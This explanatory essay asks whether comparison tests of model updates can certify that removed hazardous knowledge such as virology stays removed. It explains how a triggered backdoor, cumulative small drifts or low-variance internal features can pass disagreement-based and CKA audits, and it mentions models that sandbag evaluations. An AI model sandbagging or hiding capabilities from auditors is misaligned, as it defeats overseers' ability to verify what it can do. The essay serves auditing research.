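# Model updates that pass comparison-based safety tests while restoring hidden capabilities

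## Knowledge-removal certificates, model updates and before-and-after tests

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it began with privacy. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company has to deal with the traces the data left in a model as well as the record in a database. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now also use unlearning for safety, to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Another way to keep such knowledge out of a model is filtering, which means removing dangerous documents from the training data before training begins.

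Either way, the developer's claim applies to one particular model file, and developers replace model files often. Suppose a developer has removed hazardous virology knowledge from a language model. An independent auditor tests the model, finds no sign of the knowledge and accepts the removal. The accepted checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts) is the certified version. Some months later, the developer trains the model further on support transcripts to make it a customer-service assistant, and this updated version will replace the certified one.

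The customer service update seems unrelated to virology, and the auditor would like to avoid repeating the whole assessment. So the auditor runs the two versions side by side, looks for what changed and retests only that. This is a comparison test, which judges the difference between two versions instead of the updated version alone. The update could restore the virology knowledge without the comparison detecting it.

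### Removal and suppression

Removal takes knowledge out of the weights, whereas suppression leaves it there but stops the model from showing it. A suppressed skill is one form of hidden capability, meaning something a model can do but does not show on the prompts its auditor knows to try.

The clearest standard for removal is a model that never had the material. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) calls unlearning exact when the result is indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning only comes close to that model, either in its parameters or in its behaviour on the material in question. Developers use approximate methods because retraining a large model for every removal costs too much, but a model that is close only in behaviour may still contain the material and merely suppress it.

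*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three outcomes of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, ordinary prompts no longer draw out the knowledge, but adversarial prompts or other ways of sampling the model's answers may. In a middle state, the internal traces are weaker but partial recovery remains possible. In true forgetting, no trace of the knowledge remains in the outputs or internal representations. The survey considers this an open challenge for large language models. Most methods that train the model away from the unwanted material fall under behavioural suppression.

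*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 91.4%. On the cyber questions of WMDP, a standard multiple-choice benchmark of weapons-related knowledge, the model's score fell from 49.32% to 48.01%, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model had learned to decline open-ended requests, but anyone who could turn a problem into a choice between a few candidates could still get the facts from it.

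Measurements of model internals also show leftover information, in amounts that vary widely between methods. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the deleted data survives in a model's representations. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 0.41 bits remained after gradient-based unlearning and 0.08 bits after RMU, which steers the model's internal representation of the unwanted topic towards a random direction. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits. The tests used fictitious personal profiles, so the figures are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much virology any of them would leave behind.

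Even a model that never learned a subject, because its training data was filtered, can acquire it in later training. *DETER* (2026) measures how much biomedical text a model needs in further training to match a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtered models and models treated with RMU both needed less than half as much text as models whose developers had actively blocked the learning during the original training. An update can therefore restore virology knowledge either by uncovering what suppression left in the weights or by teaching the subject afresh.

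### What a certificate would assert

No regulator appears to certify that a language model lacks a given body of knowledge. European data-protection law requires companies to delete personal data on request, which is a different matter. Conformity assessments under the EU AI Act apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, calls for risk assessment but not for proof that knowledge has been removed. Regulators also have no agreed method of proof to write into a rule. Xue and colleagues describe a field without a standard framework, in which a model can pass one verification criterion and fail another. The virology certificate is therefore hypothetical, or at most a private arrangement between a developer and its auditor.

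A useful certificate would name the exact checkpoint, the body of knowledge, the tests, and how hard the testers tried. It could then make the narrow, checkable claim that evaluators with a specified level of access and amount of further training could not raise the model's virology score above a stated level. Current tests cannot establish the broader claim that the knowledge is gone from the weights. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which targeted retraining often recovered supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge.

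Evidence of deletion can also be a poor guide to whether data was deleted. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) want providers to be able to show users that their data is gone. Their statistic is an answer's log-probability under the original model minus its log-probability under the unlearned model, averaged over the words of the answer. A large gap on deleted material and almost none elsewhere counts as evidence of deletion. None of the eleven existing methods they tested did well on all four of their criteria, which were this measure, forgetting, retained ability and resistance to leaks.

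Their remedy trains the model directly to create the gap where it is missing. In deployment, the original model drafts the answers, and a filter discards those that the statistic flags. That may be good enough for an honest provider answering a privacy request, but it would be a poor basis for a virology certificate, because the original weights, with nothing removed, would still be running behind the filter.

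"Certified" also has a separate, mathematical meaning: a statistical guarantee that an unlearned model is close to a retrained one. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) builds on that guarantee to model an operator who chooses how strictly to unlearn and an auditor who chooses how thoroughly to inspect.

### Why auditors want to test only the difference

A deployed model rarely stays as it was when it was tested. Developers fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). They or their customers attach adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a frozen base model. They quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and sometimes merge it with another model by combining their weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European regulation think tank, adds three more changes to this list: distillation (training one model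 on another's outputs), new kinds of input such as images, and unlearning itself.

Companies that build on someone else's model may not know when it changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that outside suppliers can update a model without notice, so nobody can freeze the tested configuration. Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026) lists instability under change as a separate risk, in which a product passes its tests and later degrades with no visible change to its own code.

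Unlearning can fail even after a change that seems routine, such as quantization, which adds no new knowledge to a model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when models are compressed to 4 bits, at least on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards.

Repeating the full assessment after every change would be safe but expensive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code expects evaluators to match the abilities of likely misusers, adjusting computing time, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as needed. For virology, that requires specialists, secure handling of the questions and several training runs, even for an update about refunds and delivery dates.

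Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points during a model's life. When a full assessment falls due, the Code already allows them not to duplicate earlier parts that are "still appropriate". A comparison test would determine which parts are still appropriate.

### Precedents for retesting only what changed

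Product regulators have long dealt with this problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the original assessment must also have covered those changes. The text on EUR-Lex shows that the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, replaced a neighbouring paragraph of the article but left this rule unchanged. CERRE cites the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a substantial modification does not affect.

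The virology model fits these rules badly. An ordinary customer-service assistant would not usually count as high-risk, and CERRE observes that general-purpose systems generally lack an initial conformity assessment against which to measure a change. CERRE also gives an example that shows the risk of testing only the updated component. An update made under a pre-declared plan makes a hospital's surgical risk score more accurate for elderly patients. A separate ward alarm takes its thresholds from that score, so the alarm may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

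The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar mechanism for medical software, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes covered by it without a new application.

Aviation has stricter rules for modifications. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe the supplemental type certificate, which a company needs before it modifies a certified aircraft. The certificate covers the new part and its effect on the original design. Minor changes get a lighter procedure, and a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new type certificate. Williams and colleagues suggest the same tiers for AI models, but minor changes to a model are hard to tell from major ones.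 An engineer can calculate what a new winglet does to a wing, whereas nobody has a comparable calculation for a fine-tune. Williams and colleagues concede that a threshold based on computing power would miss modifications that remove safeguards using little compute.

The comparison follows the logic of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Lee and colleagues describe a comparative type, in which a developer argues that the system is no worse than a baseline when there is no agreed right answer. For the virology model, the developer would argue that the certified version lacks the knowledge and the updated version closely resembles it, so the updated version lacks the knowledge too.

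The conclusion can be false even when both premises are well supported. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the general point that two separately justified inferences do not automatically make a justified chain. Here, the resemblance between the models has to be of a kind that would disappear if the virology knowledge returned, and similarity on customer-service questions does not establish that. Reynolds also borrows a puzzle about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which rival descriptions fit every observation so far but differ on the next one. "Lacks virology knowledge" and "fails the auditor's virology questions" are two such descriptions.

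One form of comparison already has regulatory consequences. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for independent outside evaluators but exempts a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed. Its glossary defines a similar model as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities", among other traits, based on the information available to the provider. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists comparable benchmark performance and features such as architecture as the basis for similarity. A fine-tuned copy of the certified version would probably meet both criteria whether or not it had regained the virology.

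### The families of comparison test

Auditors can compare two versions in five broad ways.

- Answers on sampled traffic. Both versions answer the same sample of user requests, and the auditor computes the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which their answers differ.
- Benchmark score changes. Both versions take the same question sets, and the auditor looks more closely wherever a score has moved.
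- Representation similarity. The auditor feeds both versions the same inputs, records their internal activations and computes a score of how alike these are. The usual score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA.
- Model diffing. This covers methods that compare the weights, activations or output probabilities of two models to find out what a change taught the model.
- Elicitation by training. The auditor briefly fine-tunes each version on the task of concern, here virology questions, and sees whether an unshown ability appears sooner or more strongly in the updated one.

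Only elicitation by training tests for abilities that neither the original nor the updated model shows, and it takes the most resources per domain. The other tests depend on the inputs the auditor picks. If those inputs come from customer-service logs, the tests may never cover virology.

### Who could cause the failure

A dishonest developer might want to keep a capability that some customers would pay for, or to avoid the expense of removing it. It knows which tests the auditor will run and can adjust the update until the update passes. It might also build in a backdoor, a behaviour that is switched on by a particular feature of the input, called a trigger. A simpler way to cheat is to present verification results selectively, which Xue and colleagues warn that providers may do.

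A third party that supplies the fine-tune could also be responsible, in which case the developer may know as little as the auditor. Williams and colleagues distinguish companies that deliberately evade a model's safeguards from those that improve it for a legitimate purpose and raise the risk by accident. They also describe a mixed case, in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company from doing.

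A careless team may also restore removed knowledge by accident. It might train the assistant on support transcripts from a customer that supplies laboratories, which contain detailed discussion of growing viruses, or quantize the finished assistant to save money without checking how that affects the removal. Nobody has shaped such an update to get past the auditor, so choosing test questions without announcing them gives the auditor no special advantage, though it may be essential against a dishonest developer.

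Finally, the model may sandbag, meaning that it scores below its real ability on an evaluation, either because the developer designed it to or because it adopted the strategy on its own. The Code's glossary counts a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms as a case of deception. Sandbagging can also invalidate the baseline, since a version that sandbagged at its first assessment was certified on a score that understated its ability.

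### What each kind of auditor can see

Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural methods, which use a model's responses as evidence, and parametric methods, which use its internal parameters. Which methods an auditor can use depends on their access to the model.

| Who examines the update | Typical access | Comparison tests within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or outside researcher | Queries only; the certified version may no longer be online | Answers and benchmark scores |
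| Company fine-tuning through the developer's service | Queries, its own training data, a restricted fine-tuning interface | Answers, benchmark scores, limited elicitation by training |
| External evaluator with the access the Code describes | Activations, gradients, output probabilities, a version with few safety mitigations | Most of the five; comparing weights needs both sets of weights |
| The developer's own team | Both sets of weights, training data, records | All five, plus a reading of the training data |

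The external evaluator's row follows the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarises the Code's terms. Testing a version with few mitigations matters a good deal in the virology case, because refusal training and output filters can make a model that has the knowledge look like one that lacks it. An auditor with only query access would struggle to tell whether knowledge has been removed or suppressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes behavioural suppression, which holds against people who can only send prompts under standard conditions, from true forgetting, which would also hold against people who have the weights.

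Under the amended AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's AI Office may order operators to give access to their systems and explain them, require them to retain data and documents, and appoint outside experts. These powers cover only systems the Office supervises, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The customer-service assistant may not be covered if another company builds it.

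The auditor of the virology model also has to know that the "old" version supplied for the test is the checkpoint named on the certificate, and that the "new" one is what customers will use. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, recorded at certification, lets the auditor verify the old version. Verifying the new one requires a fingerprint taken from the live service, which an auditor with only query access cannot obtain.

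## What theory says a before-and-after comparison can prove

When an auditor compares the two versions' answers on sampled traffic, a perfect match proves only that they agree on that sample. How closely they agree on other traffic has to be estimated statistically.

### What agreement on a sample shows

Suppose the auditor draws n requests at random from the assistant's traffic, and the two versions agree on every one. If the true disagreement rate is p, the versions agree on each request with probability 1 − p, so the chance that they agree on all n is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%.

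The borderline value of p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the borderline is p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 agreements, the disagreement rate is therefore below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million queries a day could still give 1,000 changed answers daily, and the bound doesn't show whether those answers concern a harmless topic such as refunds or a dangerous one such as growing viruses. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) uses the same calculation to find how many random queries an evaluator needs to encounter a behaviour that affects 0.1% of inputs: 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

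| Share of traffic affected | Random queries for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Cases at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | one every ten days |

Hazardous virology questions to a customer-service assistant probably belong near the bottom of this table. If one request in ten million is such a question, a sample of 3,000 has about a 0.03% chance of containing one, so the auditor has in effect not tested the assistant on virology.

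Choosing queries carefully helps only if the evaluator has some idea which inputs might be affected. Srivastava also analyses an evaluator who chooses each query based on earlier answers. In the worst case, where the affected inputs follow no pattern the evaluator can exploit, the chance of hitting one is at most the number of queries multiplied by the share of inputs affected. For 10,000 queries and a trigger that affects one input in ten million, that limit is 0.1%.

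Srivastava is mainly concerned with a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. If the expected number of triggering inputs in an evaluator's random sample is at most 1/6, no method can estimate risk well for both a safe model and an unsafe one. For at least one of them, the average error is at least 5/24 (about a fifth) of the extra risk that the unsafe model carries.

### Certifying that an update is no worse

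Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the disagreement rate to certify model updates. This certificate is a statistical guarantee about an update and is separate from the certificate of removal. The protocol, DISCERN, relies on the fact that when two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Any difference in their error rates must come from inputs on which they disagree, so the error rate cannot rise by more than the disagreement rate. If the versions disagree on 0.5% of requests, the updated version's error rate can be at most half a percentage point higher.

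The protocol runs as follows.

1. Both versions answer the same live traffic, and the operator counts disagreements. Nobody needs to know the correct answers.
2. From the count, the operator computes an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate. The limit stays valid however often the operator checks it.
3. If the limit falls below the chosen tolerance, say 1%, the update passes.
4. If it does not, people label a sample of the disagreements, and only of those, until the labels show either that the update is worse or that any loss is within tolerance.

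Balachandran tried this on 785 pairs of models. Most were small classifiers, and 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. At a 1% tolerance, 56% of the audits of benign updates finished without any labels. When the two models disagreed too often for that, audits of benign updates needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled traffic at random. The protocol flagged 98.6% of the deliberately damaged updates that had lost at least two points of accuracy.

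DISCERN measures whether a model has become less accurate. With ordinary labels, an update that restores correct answers to virology questions would therefore count as an improvement. To detect it, the auditor would have to define a usable answer as an error. The method also excludes open-ended text that a judge has to score, which is most of what a customer-service assistant produces.

A small average change can be misleading, as compression shows. Models that had only been quantized were among the easiest for DISCERN to pass, with a median disagreement rate close to zero. Yet *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that 4-bit quantization makes existing unlearning methods fail. These results do not conflict, because the two papers studied different kinds of model. But an auditor should not conclude from near-perfect agreement on ordinary traffic that a removed capability stays removed after quantization.

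Still, a certificate of this kind is much stronger than a report that no harm was found. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing an update. The first allows release unless the data show significant harm, while the second allows it only if the data show that any harm is within tolerance. Noisy data make the first rule easier to pass and the second harder.

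In a simulation with 32 groups of inputs and 512 examples in each, the lenient rule released a harmful update in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. But in a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, the strict rule kept the old model every time because there was too little data to certify the new one. An auditor who reads "no significant change in virology score" should therefore ask how large a change the test could have detected.

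### Declaring in advance what will change

A useful update is supposed to change some answers, so it would fail a strict limit on total disagreement, as well as any test that detects whether a served model has changed at all. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) counts only unintended changes.

Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the update is meant to affect, called the declared change envelope. The developer also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of this description, so any later edit would show. After training, the old and new versions both answer a stream of unlabelled traffic. The auditor ignores inputs inside the envelope and counts every changed decision outside it as leakage, even if the new answer is better. The update passes once the upper confidence limit on the leakage rate drops below the tolerance.

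The early commitment matters because a developer who chose the region afterwards could draw it around whatever had changed and report no leakage. A developer could also report no leakage by choosing a region that covers all inputs, so Usama and Qadir want every certificate to state how much of the traffic the region contains.

The sample sizes are modest. To certify a 2% tolerance for an update that leaks nothing, any valid procedure needs about 149 samples, in line with the 3/n rule. One of their tests needs 172. Another needs 451, mainly because it has to allow for any leakage rate, but the auditor doesn't have to fix a tolerance in advance. Both tests remain valid if the auditor checks the result continuously, whereas the 3/n bound holds only if the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand. In one simulation, an auditor recomputed an ordinary confidence limit every five samples and stopped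 at the first pass. This procedure wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the tolerance, instead of the intended 5%.

Usama and Qadir then measured real updates, using 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some updates adapted a model to medicine or law, and others taught it an organisation's rule for filing news articles. Only about 7–36% of the decisions these updates changed were inside the declared region. A medical update to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 22.1% of answers to medical questions and 9.9% of answers to everything else. Because medical questions made up less than a fifth of the traffic, about two thirds of the changes fell outside medicine.

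For the medical and legal updates to the two main models, 7–13% of answers outside the region switched between right and wrong, but accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. An auditor who retested only the subjects whose scores had moved would have missed most of these changes.

Leakage closely followed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions outside the region. This divergence measures how far the updated version's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. Across 256 trained variants, the rank correlation between leakage and divergence was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An auditor who can see output probabilities can therefore get a good early estimate of leakage. But the estimate is an average over sampled inputs, so a drastic change on a very rare input hardly affects it.

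No ordinary fine-tune of the kind Usama and Qadir mainly studied met even a 5% tolerance. Most did when training also held the updated model to the old model's decisions on everyday prompts. Low leakage is then partly a result of that training, and it may not extend to prompts unlike those used in training. In one experiment, an update that rewrote a set of facts had average leakage of 5.3% in one model and 7.3% in another, but it changed 89–90% of answers about related facts that it was meant to leave alone. Usama and Qadir advise separately certifying any group of inputs that matters.

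The method could not certify any update for open-ended chat, at a tolerance of 5% or even 10%, because even an unchanged model's replies varied too much. When the same model ran twice on the same prompts, grouped into different batches for processing, 11–21% of its replies differed in substance. Changing the batches introduces tiny numerical differences, which grow as a reply gets longer. The customer-service assistant writes free text, so its auditor would first have to reduce each reply to a decision, such as whether it contains usable virology.

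### How small updates add up

Suppose a developer updates the assistant every month, and each update changes at most 5% of decisions outside its declared region. If the latest version and the certified version disagree on an input, at least one pair of consecutive versions must also disagree on it. The total drift is therefore at most the sum of the monthly limits. This limit is 25% after five updates and 100% after twenty, when it no longer rules anything out. The limit also applies only to inputs outside every region declared so far, and that set of inputs can shrink with each update.

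Usama and Qadir applied four updates in sequence and found that 19.0% of all decisions had changed outside the declared regions in a Qwen model, and 41.1% in a Llama model. When they used the training that kept decisions stable, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. For these stable sequences, adding up the limits for each step gave 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the final model directly with the original gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. The virology auditor should therefore compare every new version with the certified version as well as with its immediate predecessor.

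Balachandran also offers a guarantee for a series of updates, which limits the chance that any verdict in the series is false. Quality can still decline even if every verdict is true. Twenty updates, each correctly certified as less than one percentage point worse than the one before, could together lower quality by almost twenty points. A virology capability could return in the same way, with the score rising slightly at each update but never exceeding the tolerance in any single comparison.

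### Why a rarely triggered capability passes

Both certificates assume that the audit inputs are independent random draws from real traffic. Suppose an updated version behaves exactly like the certified one unless a request contains a trigger, in which case it answers virology questions in full. If one ordinary request in ten million contains the trigger, the two versions disagree on at most one in ten million. The update satisfies DISCERN without labels and a declared envelope for customer-service questions. Neither result is a statistical error, because the two versions behave the same on nearly all ordinary traffic.

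Someone who knows the trigger can put it in every request. Usama and Qadir show that if no kind of request becomes more than w times as common as it was in the audit, the share of leaked decisions grows by a factor of at most w. For a user who always includes the trigger, w is about ten million, which puts the limit on that share far above 100%.

The papers disclose many of these limits. Usama and Qadir say the main risk of their method is that people will read "certified" as "safe", and they exclude unsampled traffic from the guarantee. They guard against a developer who redraws the region after training, but they do not consider one who designs an update to pass the audit. In Balachandran's paper, "adversarial" describes either a faulty judge model that picks which disagreements people should label, or traffic that changes in sudden bursts.

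DISCERN's guarantee still holds with the faulty judge but does not cover the bursts, where the basic method's 95% confidence interval failed to contain the moving target in 15.9% of runs. Balachandran leaves the question of harm to unknown groups of inputs for future work. Zhang and colleagues also exclude undiscovered groups, along with later shifts in traffic.

As a partial remedy, the auditor can stop relying on traffic and instead treat virology as a separate group, write questions for it and insist that no declared envelope includes it. By the 3/n rule, if both versions give the same answers to 300 virology questions drawn at random from a large pool, they disagree on less than about 1% of the pool. This test would probably expose knowledge that a team had restored by accident, since nothing would be hiding it, but not knowledge that appears only with a trigger missing from every question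 in the pool.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) establishes that if a capable model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test that only observes behaviour can tell them apart, however fine its measurements. If the imitation is imperfect, only the inputs on which the two models differ can reveal it. An auditor who searches for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up therefore has to find one of those inputs.

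Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that detecting a backdoor can be infeasible even for an auditor who can compare the altered model's outputs with those of the genuine original. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank automating loan decisions. The company can add a backdoor to any such classifier that only someone with a secret key can use. Anyone else can query both models as often as their computing resources allow and still have no realistic chance of finding an input on which the two differ.

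The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved in any practical amount of time. Much of computer security rests on similar assumptions. The result applies only to auditors with limited computing power, because an auditor with unlimited power could find the difference by trying every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for two simple classes of model, where even an auditor who has the weights and the training data cannot efficiently distinguish a model with a backdoor from one trained honestly. Because this result concerns a single model, it does not directly settle what an auditor could learn from model diffing, where the auditor has the weights of both the certified and the updated version.

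*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a class of larger, deep networks and strengthens the guarantee. Even an observer with all the weights and unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing whether the trainer planted a backdoor.

Their networks differ substantially from ordinary language models. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never adjusts, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor also lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, rather than restoring knowledge. Bogdanov and colleagues describe other recent work on image classifiers that people actually use, but with weaker or experimental guarantees. Earlier work covered a class of language models, but only by using a method of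 scrambling programs that they consider far from practical.

So nobody has proved that a developer could hide restored virology knowledge in an ordinary chatbot from an auditor who has its weights. The result for auditors who can only query the model is more general, and so more worrying for them. But its proof is about classifiers whose outputs can be flipped, and a body of knowledge is much more to hide than a flipped output.

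### Impossible to guarantee, or merely missed

These theorems show that no efficient test can guarantee detection for every possible model, but practical tests may still work on the updates developers actually make. When a backdoor gets past a particular detector, that detector has a weakness and a better one may catch it, though people often mistake such a failure for proof that detection is impossible.

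Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, sorts earlier research by what it claims about backdoors. Some papers claim only that a backdoor evades certain detectors, others that it survives safety training, and a few that it is undetectable in the cryptographic sense. The backdoors in the last group do not enter the model through ordinary training examples.

Kaneko proves that if a model learned its trigger rule only from labelled training examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The defender can run the same training process, which is itself a method for learning the rule. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn.

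Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's models applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, and an auditor who does not yet suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that one exists, and proves nothing about detection. In a further experiment, the defender had to extract examples from the model itself, which worked well for simple rules. For the most complex rules, most runs fell short of the target accuracy.

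Access to a model's internals changes the problem in a similar way. Srivastava shows that if an evaluator has a good probe, a tool that reads from the activations whether the hidden condition is active, the difficulty of estimating the risk depends on the probe's accuracy rather than on how rare the condition is in testing. By Srivastava's formula, an evaluator whose probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition is active and when it isn't, would need about 62,000 samples to estimate the risk to within five percentage points. That assumes the evaluator already has such a probe, and inputs from actual use, before the update is released.

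Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that people should also look for protection that does not depend on detecting backdoors. Further training does not reliably remove them, since the researchers prove that some of their backdoors survive it. An outside company could instead supply a mathematical proof that it trained the model exactly as specified, including any random choices. The researchers consider this workable when the company only provides computing power. It is much harder when the company also decides how to train the model, as the developer of the customer-service update does.

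## How similarity scores between internal representations can mislead

Two versions of a model can give the same answers but compute them differently, so an auditor who can record internal activations may want to compare those too. One layer of a large language model produces thousands of numbers for each input, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) reduces the comparison to one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

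### How CKA works

Recording one layer's activations in both versions, on the same inputs, gives the auditor two tables of numbers, X for the certified version and Y for the updated version, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The auditor then centres every column by subtracting its average, so that only the differences between inputs remain. Linear CKA, the most common form, is

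CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how strongly neurons in one version vary together with neurons in the other. The bottom measures the same thing within each version, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The formula can also be understood as measuring how closely two tables match, one for each version of the model. Each table has an entry for every pair of inputs, which the auditor computes by multiplying the two inputs' activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products. A large total means that the layer responds to the two inputs similarly.

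Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same constant does not change the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because two networks trained from different random starting points can hold the same information in different neurons. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

*POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning, defends CKA as a stable measure that random variation in training hardly affects, and shows that slightly uneven stretching of the representations changes the score only slightly. A score of 0.999 would not prove that the customer-service update left the model's internals alone, because a new ability may need only a slight change.

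### A new feature that barely moves the score

Suppose a layer of the certified version has one feature, with variance 100 across the auditor's inputs. The updated version keeps this feature and adds an independent one with variance v. The numerator of CKA is then 100² and the denominator is 100 × √(100² + v²), so CKA = 100/√(100² + v²).

| Variance of the new feature | Typical size compared with the old feature | CKA |
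|---|---|---|
| 1 | one tenth | 0.99995 |
| 10 | about a third | 0.995 |
| 50 | about 70% | 0.89 |
| 100 | equal | 0.71 |

CKA weights directions by their variance, regardless of how important they are to the model's behaviour. For example, the old feature might track the length of the text, while an update adds a feature one tenth its size that separates right from wrong answers to virology questions. Later layers can easily use a feature of that size, so the updated version may have a new ability despite a score of 0.99995.

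Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, demonstrated the problem in BERT, an early language model. They split a layer's activations into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and deleted these one at a time, starting with the least variable. They also trained a simple classifier on what remained to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once the reduced activations differed more from the originals than the activations of two BERT models trained from different random seeds differed from each other.

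In BERT's last layer, CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. It did better, crossing its threshold when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was still 70%.

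Later papers found similar results. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier and found an average threshold of 99% for CKA. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), language representations reduced to their 300 leading components still had a CKA of 0.993 with the originals.

The gap between models trained from different random seeds is a loose threshold for an audit, though. An updated version starts from the certified version's weights, so the two should be much more similar than two separately trained models, and the auditor could set a stricter threshold. How strict it can be depends on how much harmless updates change the score.

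Ordinary training can also produce this kind of error, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied image models that learned new classes in stages. In some later layers, CKA showed only a minor change, while a separate test of function showed severe damage.

### Low scores for models that do the same thing

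CKA can also be close to zero for two networks that behave identically. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, construct an example with two features. One network holds M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other does the reverse. In both, the next layer divides its weights among the copies so that each feature's total contribution stays the same. The networks give the same output for every input, yet their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is about 0.20 when M is 10 and 0.02 when M is 100.

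In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied small networks with one hidden layer. They used a close relative of CKA that tabulates how similarly each network represents different inputs, then correlates the two networks' tables. This correlation can be near zero even when the networks compute exactly the same function, and it can be high when they compute different functions. The range of possible scores widens as a network gains more neurons than its function needs, eventually reaching limits that don't depend on the function.

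These results show what is possible, but an ordinary fine-tune probably would not rearrange a model so thoroughly. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity.

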